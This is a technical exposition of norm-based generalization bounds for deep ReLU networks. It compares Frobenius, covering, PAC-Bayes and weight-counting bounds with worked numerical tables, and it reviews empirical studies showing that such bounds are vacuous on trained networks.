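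The general argument assumes that the layers' Frobenius norms multiply to at most P and their spectral norms to at least Γ. The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at least 1 in every layer, and the ratios multiply to at most P/Γ, so the smallest ratio among the first r layers is at most (P/Γ)^{1/r}. If P/Γ = 100 and r = 100, some layer has a ratio of at most 1.047, and its second singular value is at most 31% of its largest. With r = 1,000, some layer's second singular value is at most 10% of its largest.

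Replacing that layer by its rank-one part changes the network's output by at most the same percentage of the largest output that the spectral norms allow. After a layer of rank one, everything depends on a single number. The altered network is thus a network of depth at most r followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, and adding such a function raises the complexity only by logarithmic factors, plus a term of order 1/√m. What remains is a choice of r. The shallow part contributes about √(r/m) and the replacement about √(ln(P/Γ)/r). They balance when r is about √(m ln(P/Γ)), and for a loss with slope at most 1/γ the bound becomes, up to a constant,

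(PB/γ) · min( (ln m)^{3/4} √(ln(P/Γ)) / m^{1/4}, √(d/m) ).

Ignoring logarithms, the first term shrinks as m^{−1/4}, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, whereas the usual m^{−1/2} rate takes four times as many. With 60,000 examples and P/Γ = 100, the first term is smaller than the second only for networks deeper than about 41,000 layers. The second term, which grows as √d, therefore gives the better bound for networks that people build. The first term is of interest because it stays finite at unlimited depth.

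The condition on Γ is mild for a classifier. No output can exceed B times the product of the spectral norms, so a network that reaches margin γ on even one example must have a product of spectral norms of at least γ/B. Golowich and colleagues stress that keeping P bounded is a much stronger condition. If every layer has Frobenius norm at least 2, P is at least 2^d.

### The same bounds in terms of S

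Since P is at most (S/d)^{d/2}, with equality for balanced ReLU networks, a limit on S means different things at different depths.

| Depth d | Largest P when S = 12 | S needed for P = 100 | P when every layer has norm 2 (S = 4d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 200 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 65 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 40 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 28 | 64 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 1 | 26 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 32 | 1,048,576 |

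With S fixed at 12, the largest possible P rises until about depth 4 and then falls toward zero. At depth 20, the average layer has a squared norm of 0.6 and shrinks the signal, so no output can exceed about 0.006 times the length of the input. In general, the largest possible P peaks at d = S/e, where it equals e^{S/(2e)}.

For a fixed S, the guarantee therefore holds for all widths and depths at once, at the usual rate of 1/√m. For S = 12, the product of (S/d)^{d/2} and the depth factor √(2d ln 2) + 1 is largest at depth 5, where it is about 32, so the complexity is at most about 32B/√m for every architecture. This bound has little practical value, because very deep networks with a fixed S can only produce outputs close to zero.

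In a deep network, S has to grow with depth to keep the output from shrinking toward zero. The third column shows the smallest S that allows P = 100. It is 200 with two layers and only 25 with ten, then rises again because each further layer needs a norm of about 1 to pass the signal on.

So S is a poor measure for comparing networks of different depth. A network of depth 2 with S = 100 has P at most 50, while a network of depth 10 with S = 60 can have P as large as 7,776. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about the smallest S/d needed to represent a function at two depths, noting that the comparison depends on how one combines the norms of the layers. A fairer comparison uses PB/γ together with the depth factor.

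### What no proof can remove

The last column of the table grows as 2^d, and for some data the number of examples must grow this way. The construction that labels all m = 2^D sign vectors arbitrarily has a norm product P of at most m log₂ m. Extra layers with one neuron and a weight of 1 pass its result on without increasing P. Because the ReLU would erase negative outputs, the network outputs 2 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, and the output is compared with 1. This change at most doubles P. A class that allows norm product P therefore shatters at least about P/(2 log₂ P) points.

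At depth 10 with S = 40, P can reach 1,024, and the networks can fit every labelling of 64 points. At depth 20 with S = 80, the average squared norm per layer is still 4, but the networks can fit every labelling of 32,768 points. If the data are spread evenly over those points, no method can learn the class from far fewer examples than there are points. The input vectors have only 6 coordinates in the first case and 15 in the second, so their length explains little of the difference.

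Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that a limit on the overall norm cannot avoid exponential dependence on the depth d. Their formula, which covers all the norms they study, gives a sample size of at least about S^{d/4}, but it leaves out the division by d in the step from sum to product. With the division restored, their conclusion holds when S grows in proportion to d and exceeds it, as in the last column of the table. It fails for a fixed S, because the class of networks eventually shrinks as d grows.

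For ReLU networks, the lower limit of PB/√(2m) rules out replacing the product of the layers' norms with some better function of them. Golowich and colleagues prove a similar limit for every Schatten norm, although beyond depth 1 their construction uses an activation that mixes neurons. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, do the same for the product K of the layers' largest row sums of absolute weights. For ReLU networks of any depth with at least one hidden layer, the complexity is at least Ks/(2√2 √m), where s is the largest root mean square value of any input coordinate. The proof needs only two hidden neurons, which together compute a multiple of that coordinate.

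These results concern whole classes of networks, and a particular network can be far simpler than its norms suggest. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and discards the second, and the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and discards the first. The product of the norms is 100, but the output is always zero. If the next layer used the first coordinate instead, the norms would be the same but the output would be 100 times the first input coordinate. A bound that depends only on norms therefore has to be large enough to cover both networks.

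### Depth at a fixed scale

A deeper network with a larger P can produce larger outputs, which may explain part of the apparent power of depth. To separate the effect of depth from that of scale, we can fix the scale of the functions and ask whether more layers still enlarge the class. Nakhleh and Nowak do this by considering all functions with path norm at most 1, since the path norm scales with the function at every depth.

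For inputs that are single numbers between −1 and 1, depth provably adds almost nothing, a result called depth saturation. Every function in the class, at any depth, equals a function in the two-layer class multiplied by at most 2. The proof tracks the total change in the function's slope over the interval, plus a term for each end of the interval that depends on the function's value and slope there. This sum is at most 2 for a straight line with slope and offset between −1 and 1. Taking weighted sums of functions does not raise that maximum if the absolute weights add up to at most 1.

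The remaining step is the ReLU, which can add a bend where the function crosses zero but flattens the function wherever it is negative. For the function x, the change in slope contributes 0 and each end contributes 1. For σ(x), the bend contributes 1, the right end 1 and the left end 0, so the total is 2 in both cases. The ReLU never increases the total, so the total stays at most 2 through any number of layers. The two-layer path norm is never larger than this total.

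The total for |x| is 4, since its slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1. Its path norm is therefore at least 2 at every depth, and the two-layer network σ(x) + σ(−x) already achieves 2.

Matus Telgarsky's well-known argument for depth uses a function that needs far fewer neurons in a deep network but has a large path norm at any depth. It starts with a triangle function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. Applying the triangle ten times in succession gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth. A deep network can compute this sawtooth with three neurons per layer, while a two-layer network needs at least 1,023 neurons. The sawtooth's slope is 1,024 in size and reverses 1,023 times, so by Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem its path norm is at least 1,023 × 1,024, just over a million, at any depth. The direct deep construction has a sum of squares S of only about 690. Each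 repetition adds one layer, which raises S by about 73 but roughly quadruples the path norm. If we halve the triangle's height before repeating it, the output is the same small triangle however many times we repeat it.

With more input coordinates, the result limits the total change in slope along any line through the center to 2, at every depth, for inputs of length at most 1. The wave cos(πnx)/(4πn) has a slope of at most 1/4 everywhere, but its total change in slope is n. When n exceeds 2, the class therefore excludes any function that follows this wave along such a line.

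Depth can still help in higher dimensions. Nakhleh and Nowak note that a suitably scaled pyramid, max(0, a − |x_1| − |x_2|), belongs to the three-layer class, although its two-layer norm is infinite. Ongie and Parhi find the same pattern for weight decay. The sets of functions with finite cost form a hierarchy as depth grows, and going from depth 2 to depth 3 already adds new functions.

We only partly know how much larger the deeper classes are. One measure of size is metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a class. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks of any depth, it grows at most like (d + ln D)/ε², up to logarithms. For two-layer networks it grows at least like 1/ε^{2D/(D+3)}, and this lower bound also holds for deeper classes because they contain the two-layer class. The exponent in the lower bound is 1.54 for D = 10 input coordinates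 and 1.94 for D = 100. Since the exponent in the upper bound is 2, depth can barely change the exponent when the input dimension is high.

Maiale and colleagues use the limits on complexity to prove lower bounds on the error with which norm-limited deep networks can approximate smooth functions. To approximate every function in a smooth class closely, the networks would need a complexity nearly as large as that of the class. But their complexity is at most BK√(2(d + ln D))/√m, where B is here the largest absolute input coordinate. Smaller errors therefore require a larger K√(d + ln D), and doubling K increases this quantity at least as much as quadrupling the depth d.

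### Three layers against two

Parkinson and colleagues showed that, with no limit on width, weight decay can need far fewer examples with three layers than with two. Each input is a pair of random unit vectors in n dimensions, and the target is a sawtooth function of √n times their inner product, with a number of teeth proportional to n. A three-layer learner that minimizes the sum of squared weights, subject to a small enough training error, reaches squared error ε with a number of examples proportional to n^15/ε². With fewer than 2^{Cn} examples, for some constant C, a two-layer learner has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001, even if its weight decay setting is chosen using the true error.

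The proof for two layers first shows that any good approximation of the target must have an S that is exponential in n. Any two-layer network with a small S is close to a narrow one, because a random sample of its neurons, suitably weighted, gives nearly the same function, and Amit Daniely had already shown that narrow two-layer networks cannot approximate the target. The proof then shows that some two-layer network fits the training examples exactly with an S that grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. A learner that prefers small weights will never choose a network with a larger S than that one. Unless there are exponentially many examples, the S of the learner's network is therefore too small for it to approximate the target.

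Three layers succeed because one hidden layer can approximate the inner product and the next can form the sawtooth, with S/3 growing only as n^{5/2}. At depth 3 the norm product is (S/3)^{3/2}, and the squared loss squares it, so the generalization gap is of order (S/3)³/√m. Keeping this gap constant as n grows therefore needs m of order n^15. For n = 10 that is 10^15 examples, though Parkinson and colleagues expect that far fewer would be enough.

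There is no separation in the opposite direction. If two layers can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in n, three layers can too, because inserting a layer that copies the input turns a two-layer network with small weight norm into a three-layer network whose weight norm is also small. In the proof, three layers may need up to about the sixth power of the number of examples that two layers need.

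Nakhleh and Nowak attribute separations of this kind to compounded rescaling, which S undercounts. That explains the repeated triangle, where rescaling compounds over many layers, but it is less convincing here because the deeper network has only three. Its path norm is at most (S/3)^{3/2}, which is still polynomial in n, while the two-layer path norm must be exponential. The third layer therefore still has an advantage when the networks are compared by path norm instead of S.

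The targets are unusual in that they become steeper without limit as n grows. Parkinson and colleagues regard a separation for targets of bounded slope as an unsolved problem. They also assume that the learner finds the best trade-off between training error and S, so their analysis does not cover what gradient descent would do at either depth.

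## How does it compare with bounds built on spectral norms?

The norm product P can be huge even when a network doesn't stretch any input. A 100 by 100 matrix that preserves the length of every vector, such as a rotation, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. Four such layers multiply P by 10,000, although a signal passing through them never grows. Two bounds from 2017 instead multiply the layers' spectral norms and put Frobenius-like norms in a sum over layers. This avoids exponential growth with depth when the spectral norms are close to 1, but it adds explicit factors of depth and, in one of the two bounds, of width.

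### The two formulas

Write s_k for the spectral norm of layer k. Write r_k for its row sum, which is the total length of the incoming weight vectors of all its neurons. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that the test error exceeds the training margin error at γ by at most about

(B/(γ√m)) · s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_d · ((r_1/s_1)^{2/3} + … + (r_d/s_d)^{2/3})^{3/2}.

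This leaves out constants, logarithms of m and H, and the confidence term. The product s_1 ⋯ s_d limits how far the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. The last factor has one term per layer. The row sum of a matrix is at least its Frobenius norm, which is at least its spectral norm, so every ratio is at least 1 and the last factor is at least d^{3/2}. Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound is therefore vacuous once d exceeds about m^{1/3}, even if B s_1 ⋯ s_d/γ is only 1. For 60,000 examples, m^{1/3} is about 39 layers.

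The theorem covers any Lipschitz activation that maps zero to zero, including those that mix neurons. r_k can also measure the distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the identity in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of classes.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a bound for ReLU networks with the same first two factors:

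(B/(γ√m)) · s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_d · d √(H ln(dH)) · √(‖W_1‖_F²/s_1² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²/s_d²).

This bound sums the Frobenius norms across layers, but it depends explicitly on the width H. Each ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is again at least 1, so the factors after the spectral norms have a product of at least d^{3/2}√H. With 100 neurons per layer and 60,000 examples, the bound is vacuous beyond eight layers.

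### Covering the class with a finite list

Bartlett and colleagues' proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, called a cover. On the training inputs, the outputs of every network in the class are within a distance ε of the outputs of some network on the list. As in the argument about weights stored in 32 bits, the logarithm of the list's length controls the generalization gap.

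The proof begins with a single layer. Let X be the table of the layer's inputs over the whole sample, and ‖X‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before the activation, the layer's output is a sum with one term per weight, where each term multiplies the weight by a column of X. Each term is therefore a multiple of a building block, which is a column of X scaled to length 1 and assigned to one neuron. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the multipliers add up to at most r‖X‖, where r is the row sum.

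Now draw k blocks at random, with probabilities proportional to the multipliers. Their average, scaled by the total, misses the true output by about r‖X‖/√k, so about (r‖X‖/ε)² blocks are enough for an error of ε. There are at most 2H² different blocks (counting the input coordinates in H), so the logarithm of the number of possible selections is at most

(r‖X‖/ε)² · ln(2H²).

The width enters only through the logarithm. This step uses Maurey's sparsification lemma, which is why the row sum appears in the bound. Bartlett and colleagues note that using the Frobenius norm here instead would add a factor of the layer's dimension, even for the simplest X.

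To combine the layers, the proof bounds both the size of each layer's inputs and the growth of its errors. The inputs to layer k are at most s_1 ⋯ s_{k−1} times as large as the original data, and later layers enlarge an error made in layer k by at most s_{k+1} ⋯ s_d. If layer k may contribute δ_k to the final error, the logarithm of the length of its list is proportional to (c_k/δ_k)², where c_k = s_1 ⋯ s_d ‖X‖ · r_k/s_k. The sum of these logarithms is smallest when the total error ε is divided among the layers in proportion to c_k^{2/3}, and it is then proportional to (c_1^{2/3} + … + c_d^{2/3})³/ε², which explains the odd exponents in the bound. With two layers, c_1 = 8, c_2 = 1 and ε = 1, an even division gives 4 × 64 + 4 × 1 = 260, while the best division, δ_1 = 0.8 and δ_2 = 0.2, gives 100 + 25 = 125.

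### Adding noise to the weights

The other proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees for randomly chosen predictors. The analyst picks a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. After training, the analyst adds random noise to the learned weights w. With high probability, the noisy network's average test error exceeds its average training error by at most a multiple of √(KL/m), where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior.

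If the prior and the noise are both normal distributions with standard deviation τ in every weight, one centered at zero and the other at w, then

KL = S/(2τ²).

The weight decay penalty thus appears directly. More noise makes the bound smaller, but too much would change the predictions. The proof requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4. The difference between two outputs then changes by less than γ/2, so the noisy network's errors at margin γ/2 lie between the original network's plain errors and its errors at margin γ. The guarantee therefore also applies to the original weights.

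How much noise is allowed depends on three estimates.

1. Suppose the noise in layer k is a matrix U_k with spectral norm at most s_k/d. Each layer then stretches by at most 1 + 1/d times as much as before, and (1 + 1/d)^d is less than e. The output changes by at most eB · s_1 ⋯ s_d · (‖U_1‖/s_1 + … + ‖U_d‖/s_d), where ‖U_k‖ is the spectral norm.
2. With probability at least one half, every noise matrix has a spectral norm of at most τ√(2H ln(4dH)).
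3. Rescaling a ReLU network can give all layers the same spectral norm β without changing the function. The largest allowed τ is then γ/(42 dBβ^{d−1} √(H ln(4dH))).

Putting this τ into S/(2τ²) gives the theorem. The factor d comes from adding the noise of d layers, and √H comes from the spectral norm of a random matrix. The sum of Frobenius ratios is S/β², where S is the total squared norm of the rescaled network. Since the prior cannot depend on the trained weights, the proof covers a grid of values of β, as the argument for linear predictors does for M.

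The bound is never tighter than the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues, who derive it from theirs using two inequalities: the row sum of a layer with H rows is at most √H times its Frobenius norm, and (a_1^{2/3} + … + a_d^{2/3})^{3/2} is at most d√(a_1² + … + a_d²). Up to logarithms, the two bounds agree when all neurons in a layer have weight vectors of equal length and the ratios are the same in every layer.

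The first preprint of the covering result used the sum of absolute weights instead of the row sum. For a 100 by 100 length-preserving matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, the sum of absolute weights is 1,000 and the row sum is 100. Neyshabur and colleagues compared their bound with that earlier version and found theirs smaller for dense weights and the covering bound smaller for extremely sparse ones.

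### The same network under each bound

The table compares the bounds on a network of d − 1 square layers of size 100 that preserve length, followed by an output vector of norm 1. Each square layer has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 10 and row sum 100. The comparison uses B = γ = 1, the most favorable case, because no output of this network can exceed 1. Each entry is the number that the bound divides by √m, without constants and logarithms. The Frobenius bound is the version with the √d factor, √d · P. The last column comes from the VC dimension and is the square root of the product of the depth and the number of weights.

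| Depth d | Frobenius bound | Covering bound | PAC-Bayes bound | Counting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 107 | 201 | 142 |
| 3 | 173 | 293 | 425 | 246 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 532 | 694 | 347 |
| 5 | 22,361 | 814 | 1,001 | 448 |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^9 | 2,721 | 3,002 | 949 |

At depth 5 the covering bound is 27 times smaller than the Frobenius bound, and it falls below 1 with about 660,000 examples rather than 500 million. From depth 4 onwards, however, the bound from counting weights is smaller than every norm-based bound in the table. Neyshabur and colleagues explain that norm-based bounds can improve on counting only if the weights have some special structure, which unstructured random matrices lack. Their own bound improves on counting only when the Frobenius norm is well below √(H/d) times the spectral norm. For H = 100 and d = 5, √(H/d) is about 4.5, but the Frobenius norm of the length-preserving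 layers is 10 times their spectral norm.

At depths 2 and 3, the Frobenius bound is smaller than the covering bound for any weights, as long as the network has one output. No row of a matrix W is longer than the matrix's spectral norm s, so the sum r of its row lengths is at least ‖W‖_F²/s. If t is a layer's ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, its ratio r/s is then at least t². At depth 3, the last factor of the covering bound is at least (t_1^{4/3} + t_2^{4/3} + 1)^{3/2}, which is at least 2.83 t_1 t_2. The corresponding factor in the Frobenius bound is 1.73 t_1 t_2. The covering bound can be smaller only from depth 4 onwards, when three or more ratios multiply in the Frobenius bound.

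### Which weight matrices favor which bound

Every network in the next table has depth 5, an output vector of norm 1 and a spectral norm of 1 in each layer. The four square layers differ from row to row. Counting weights gives 448 in every row.

| Each square layer | Frobenius bound | Covering bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves length (100 equal singular values) | 22,361 | 814 | 1,001 |
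| Four equal singular values, spread over all 100 rows | 36 | 168 | 206 |
| Four equal singular values, in four rows | 36 | 37 | 206 |
| Rank one, spread over all 100 rows | 2.2 | 87 | 112 |
| Rank one, in a single row | 2.2 | 11 | 112 |

The Frobenius bound depends only on the singular values. It is by far the smallest when each layer passes on essentially one direction, but it worsens quickly as layers pass on more directions. The covering bound also depends on how the weights are divided among neurons, and is smaller when a few neurons have long weight vectors than when many have short ones. In deep networks whose layers pass on many directions equally well, the covering bound is much smaller than the Frobenius bound. Sellke's refinement, which uses both kinds of norm, reduces the depth factor but keeps the product P, so it does not change this ranking.

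Weight decay on deep networks favors low rank, which pushes the layers toward the lower rows of the table. But the covering bound still depends on width if only S is limited. A rank-one layer with Frobenius norm 1 that is spread evenly over its rows has a row sum of √H, which is 10 for 100 neurons and 100 for 10,000. Only the Frobenius bound gives a guarantee for weight decay that holds at every width.

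### Noise that depends on direction

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, allow more noise in directions that affect the output less. They describe a network's sensitivity by a matrix A such that noise u changes the outputs by at most the length of Au, then choose the noise that keeps the KL divergence small.

For a general ReLU network, they take A to be a multiple of the identity in each layer. The new bound then contains H where the older one has √(H ln(dH)). With width H = 100 and depth d = 5, these factors are 100 and 25, so the new bound is four times as large. It removes a logarithm of the depth, but even with ten neurons per layer, that makes it smaller than the older bound only beyond about 2,200 layers.

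Another version replaces the width with K by using a low-rank A, on the grounds that a network with K outputs responds to only K directions of noise in each layer. For the length-preserving network of depth 5 with one output, the number falls from 1,001 to 100, which is below both the covering bound and the bound from counting weights. However, Yi and colleagues state that this version holds only for networks whose response to noise matches the chosen A, and that other networks need the looser version.

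This condition is hard to meet. For a linear predictor w·x, noise added to w at right angles to x leaves the prediction at x unchanged but alters it at other inputs, so no A of rank one can limit the change at all inputs in a ball. The low-rank version therefore does not change the comparison for fully connected networks in general. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights (a filter) at many positions, the framework gives bounds that count each filter weight once instead of once per position.

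### Why the spectral norm alone cannot remove width

The product of spectral norms has to appear in the bound, so ideally the bound would depend only on the spectral norms, with no row sums or width factors. Bartlett and colleagues show that for ReLU networks with at least two neurons in every layer before the output, the complexity is at least a constant times this product times the root mean square length of the inputs, divided by √m.

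Such a bound cannot hold in general. In the width-dependent constructions of Golowich and colleagues, limits on the spectral norms alone allow a complexity of at least a constant times

B s_1 ⋯ s_d √H/(γ√m),

where 1/γ is the slope of the loss. These constructions need several outputs at depth 1 and a neuron-mixing activation beyond it, so they leave some doubt about ordinary networks.

The growth with width that Vardi and colleagues proved for two-layer ReLU networks with one output removes this doubt. If the hidden layer has spectral norm at most M and the output weights have length at most b, the class shatters a number of points proportional to

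(bMB/γ)² H

at margin γ, provided that the inputs have enough coordinates and that this number is large enough compared with H and (MB)². With bMB/γ = 10 and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives 100,000 points, up to a constant. Without the ReLU, the network would be a linear predictor and could shatter only about 100.

This is because applying the ReLU to each entry of a matrix can greatly increase its spectral norm. For example, if the entries of an n by n matrix are 1/√n or −1/√n, each with probability one half, its spectral norm stays near 2 however large n is, as with random starting weights. Taking absolute values makes every entry 1/√n and raises the spectral norm to √n, which is 100 for n = 10,000. Since σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the ReLU averages the original matrix with its absolute value, giving a spectral norm of about 50.

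The proof turns this into a network that can fit any labels. The inputs are m perpendicular vectors of length B. For a given labelling, each hidden neuron receives +δ or −δ, chosen at random, on every input with label 1, and 0 on every input with label 0. All output weights are b/√H. On an input with label 1, about half the neurons receive +δ and the ReLU sets the rest to 0, so the output is about b√H δ/2. On an input with label 0, the output is 0. Without the ReLU, the positive and negative signals would nearly cancel.

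An H by m matrix of random signs has a spectral norm of order only √H + √m, although its Frobenius norm is √(Hm). When m is at least H, δ can therefore be as large as a constant times MB/√m. The output on inputs with label 1 is then of order bMB√(H/m), which stays above the margin until m reaches a constant times (bMB/γ)² H.

The Frobenius guarantee gives the same number of examples, up to logarithms, because a matrix with H rows and spectral norm M has a Frobenius norm of at most M√H. So if only the spectral norm is limited, no bound for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and high-dimensional inputs can do much better than converting to the Frobenius norm.

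The requirement of many input coordinates matters in principle. Golowich and colleagues note that a network with bounded spectral norms is a Lipschitz function, and that the class of all Lipschitz functions has a complexity of order B s_1 ⋯ s_d/(γ m^{1/D}), which contains neither width nor depth. But for images with D = 784 pixels, m^{1/784} is only 1.014 at 60,000 examples, and halving the bound takes 2^784 times as many examples.

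### Smooth activations

The construction depends on the ReLU's corner at zero, which looks the same at every scale. It works for any activation with such a corner, including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. A smooth activation is nearly linear for very small signals, so the random signs cancel again.

Vardi and colleagues prove a guarantee for activations that equal a power series, σ(z) = a_1 z + a_2 z² + …, for all z up to MB in size. For one hidden layer of any width, the complexity is at most

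(b/√m) · (|a_1| MB + |a_2| (MB)² + |a_3| (MB)³ + …),

provided the sum is finite. It contains the spectral norm M and no Frobenius norm.

The activation σ(z) = z² shows how this is possible. With it, the network's output is a linear function of the products of pairs of input coordinates, and the coefficients form the matrix W^T diag(v) W, where v is the vector of output weights. This matrix has Frobenius norm at most bM² at any width. The vector of products has Euclidean norm at most B², so the bound for linear predictors gives bM²B²/√m.

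The sum can be very large for activations closer to those in use. GELU equals such a series, and its sum is at most MB/2 + (MB)² e^{(MB)²/2}/√(2π), which is 13 for MB = 2 but 2.7 million for MB = 5. The ReLU has no such series, but Vardi and colleagues study smooth approximations that stay within about 0.28/r of it, where r is a sharpness parameter. For MB = 2, their formula gives 124 at r = 1 and 40 million at r = 2.

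For deeper networks, they extend the result only to activations of the form z^k. With the squaring activation and three hidden layers, each with spectral norm at most M, the bound is bM^14 B^8/√m. They leave other smooth activations in deep networks open and conjecture that existing upper bounds for deeper networks are all fairly loose.

### Convolutional layers

In a convolutional layer, every hidden neuron applies the same filter to a different patch of the input. The neurons therefore cannot have unrelated random weights, and the construction above fails. Vardi and colleagues show that a convolutional hidden layer followed by a linear output layer has complexity at most

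√(2q) · LbMB/√m

for any activation with Lipschitz constant L and σ(0) = 0, where q is the largest number of patches that contain the same input coordinate. For patches of five neighboring coordinates, q is 5 if the patches shift by one coordinate at a time and 1 if they do not overlap. In the worst case, when one coordinate belongs to every patch, q equals the width and the bound is no better than before. The proof relies on the fact that the spectral norm of the layer is at least the length of the filter. Vardi and colleagues do not know whether the factor q is necessary.

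If the output is instead the maximum over all patches, with no output weights to train, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of patches, apart from logarithms of m. Vardi and colleagues prove that this logarithm is unavoidable. They arrange 2^p patches so that the position of a filter's single nonzero weight can encode p labels. Input i contains a single 1, and some patch lines it up with the nonzero weight exactly when label i is 1. The network then outputs 1 on the inputs with label 1 and 0 on the others, so it can fit any labelling of p points while the spectral norm of the layer stays at 1.

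## How large are the bounds for networks that people train?

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. Take a ReLU network with three layers, each of Frobenius norm 10, and inputs of length at most 10. That is roughly the length of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The sum of squares S is 300 and the norm product P is 1,000. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bound with the √d factor limits the Rademacher complexity to

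3.04 × 1,000 × 10/√60,000 ≈ 124.

The margin inequality doubles the complexity, so at a margin of 1 the bound on the test error is about 248, which is vacuous. Reducing the complexity to 0.1 would take about 9 × 10^10 examples.

Larger margins would lower the bound, but it falls below 1 only if nearly all of them exceed 248. That is 2.5% of PB = 10,000, the upper limit on this network's outputs. If each layer actually stretches its input by a factor of 2 instead of 10, the outputs reach only 80, too small for margins of 248.

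### Values measured on trained networks

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated a norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues on two networks trained in the usual way. A convolutional network with a test error of 0.5% on MNIST had a bound of 3.1 × 10^8 percent, though no error rate can exceed 100%. A ResNet, which is a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 3.8 × 10^21 percent. Bazinet and colleagues attribute these large bounds to the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the outputs grow, so training keeps enlarging the weights.

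Networks trained with ordinary amounts of weight decay still have very large bounds. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks of depth 10 on MNIST with a weight decay of 0.0005. The test error exceeded the training error by about 2 percentage points at every width. The spectral-norm measure of Bartlett and colleagues, divided by the margin, was between 2 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^16 and was largest for the widest network.

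### Does the bound move with the test error?

A bound of a million could still be informative if it rose and fell with the test error. In an early test of this, Neyshabur and a different group of coauthors reported in 2019 that as two-layer networks became wider, their test error fell while the norm-based measures grew. Much of that growth comes from the starting weights, whose Frobenius norm grows as √H. Neyshabur and coauthors therefore measured each neuron's distance from its starting weights, but their bound still contains a term that grows as √H, as Lei and Xie point out.

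Jiang and colleagues (2020) widened the comparison to thousands of networks trained with different settings, and correlated many measures with test performance. Some norm-based measures correlated in the wrong direction, with larger values for networks that generalized better. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) asked that a measure hold up under each kind of change, not just correlate well on average. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, sum up both studies as showing that no single measure explains generalization under every intervention. They add that such comparisons often check only whether a measure moves in the right direction, not by how much.

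Varying the number of training examples is a harder test, because a bound on the generalization gap should at least shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and no weight decay. They stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which makes the runs comparable.

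The test error fell as m^{−0.43}. Over the same range, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^{0.4}, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The two spectral-norm bounds from 2017 therefore grew at least as fast as m^{0.68}. At these rates, ten times as many examples cut the test error to 37% of its former value and made the bounds almost five times as large. By contrast, a bound based on the number of weights shrinks as 1/√m.

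Nagarajan and Kolter did not plot the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues, but they expected it to be no great improvement because it contains nearly the same norms. It shrinks with more data only if P/γ grows more slowly than √m. At depth 5, if ten times as many examples raise each layer's norm by 26%, P rises by a factor of √10 and the bound stays the same for a fixed γ. The results also depend on the training procedure, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

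### A classifier that generalizes without a uniform guarantee

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that these bounds are large because of the method used to prove them, uniform convergence. A uniform convergence bound limits the largest difference between sample error and true error over all functions in a class, for all but a fraction δ of samples. Shrinking the class can tighten the bound, and the extreme case keeps only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear problem in which even this class gives a bound close to 1, although the trained classifier makes almost no errors.

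Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so it determines the label. The second consists of D independent normal random numbers, each with variance 32/D, so it has length about 5.7 and is independent of the label. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which sets the weights to the sum of y_i x_i over the sample.

On a new input, the first part adds 4y to the output. The second adds noise with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), which is about 1 for m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The noise reverses the sign of the output for about one input in 25,000.

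On a training input, the weights contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about 32y and brings the output to 36y. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the outputs become 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all these inputs wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the normal distribution is symmetric. So if δ is at most 1/4, any collection of typical samples contains some sample together with its reversal. The classifier trained on that sample has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversal, and the uniform bound cannot be smaller than the difference between these errors.

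The norm-based bound fails here because the weights grow with the sample size m. Every example adds its own noise to them, so their norm is about 6√m, which cancels the √m in the denominator of MB/√m. With B = 5.7 and a margin of 36, the complexity term in the margin inequality is 1.9 at every sample size, so the bound on the error rate is always above 1.

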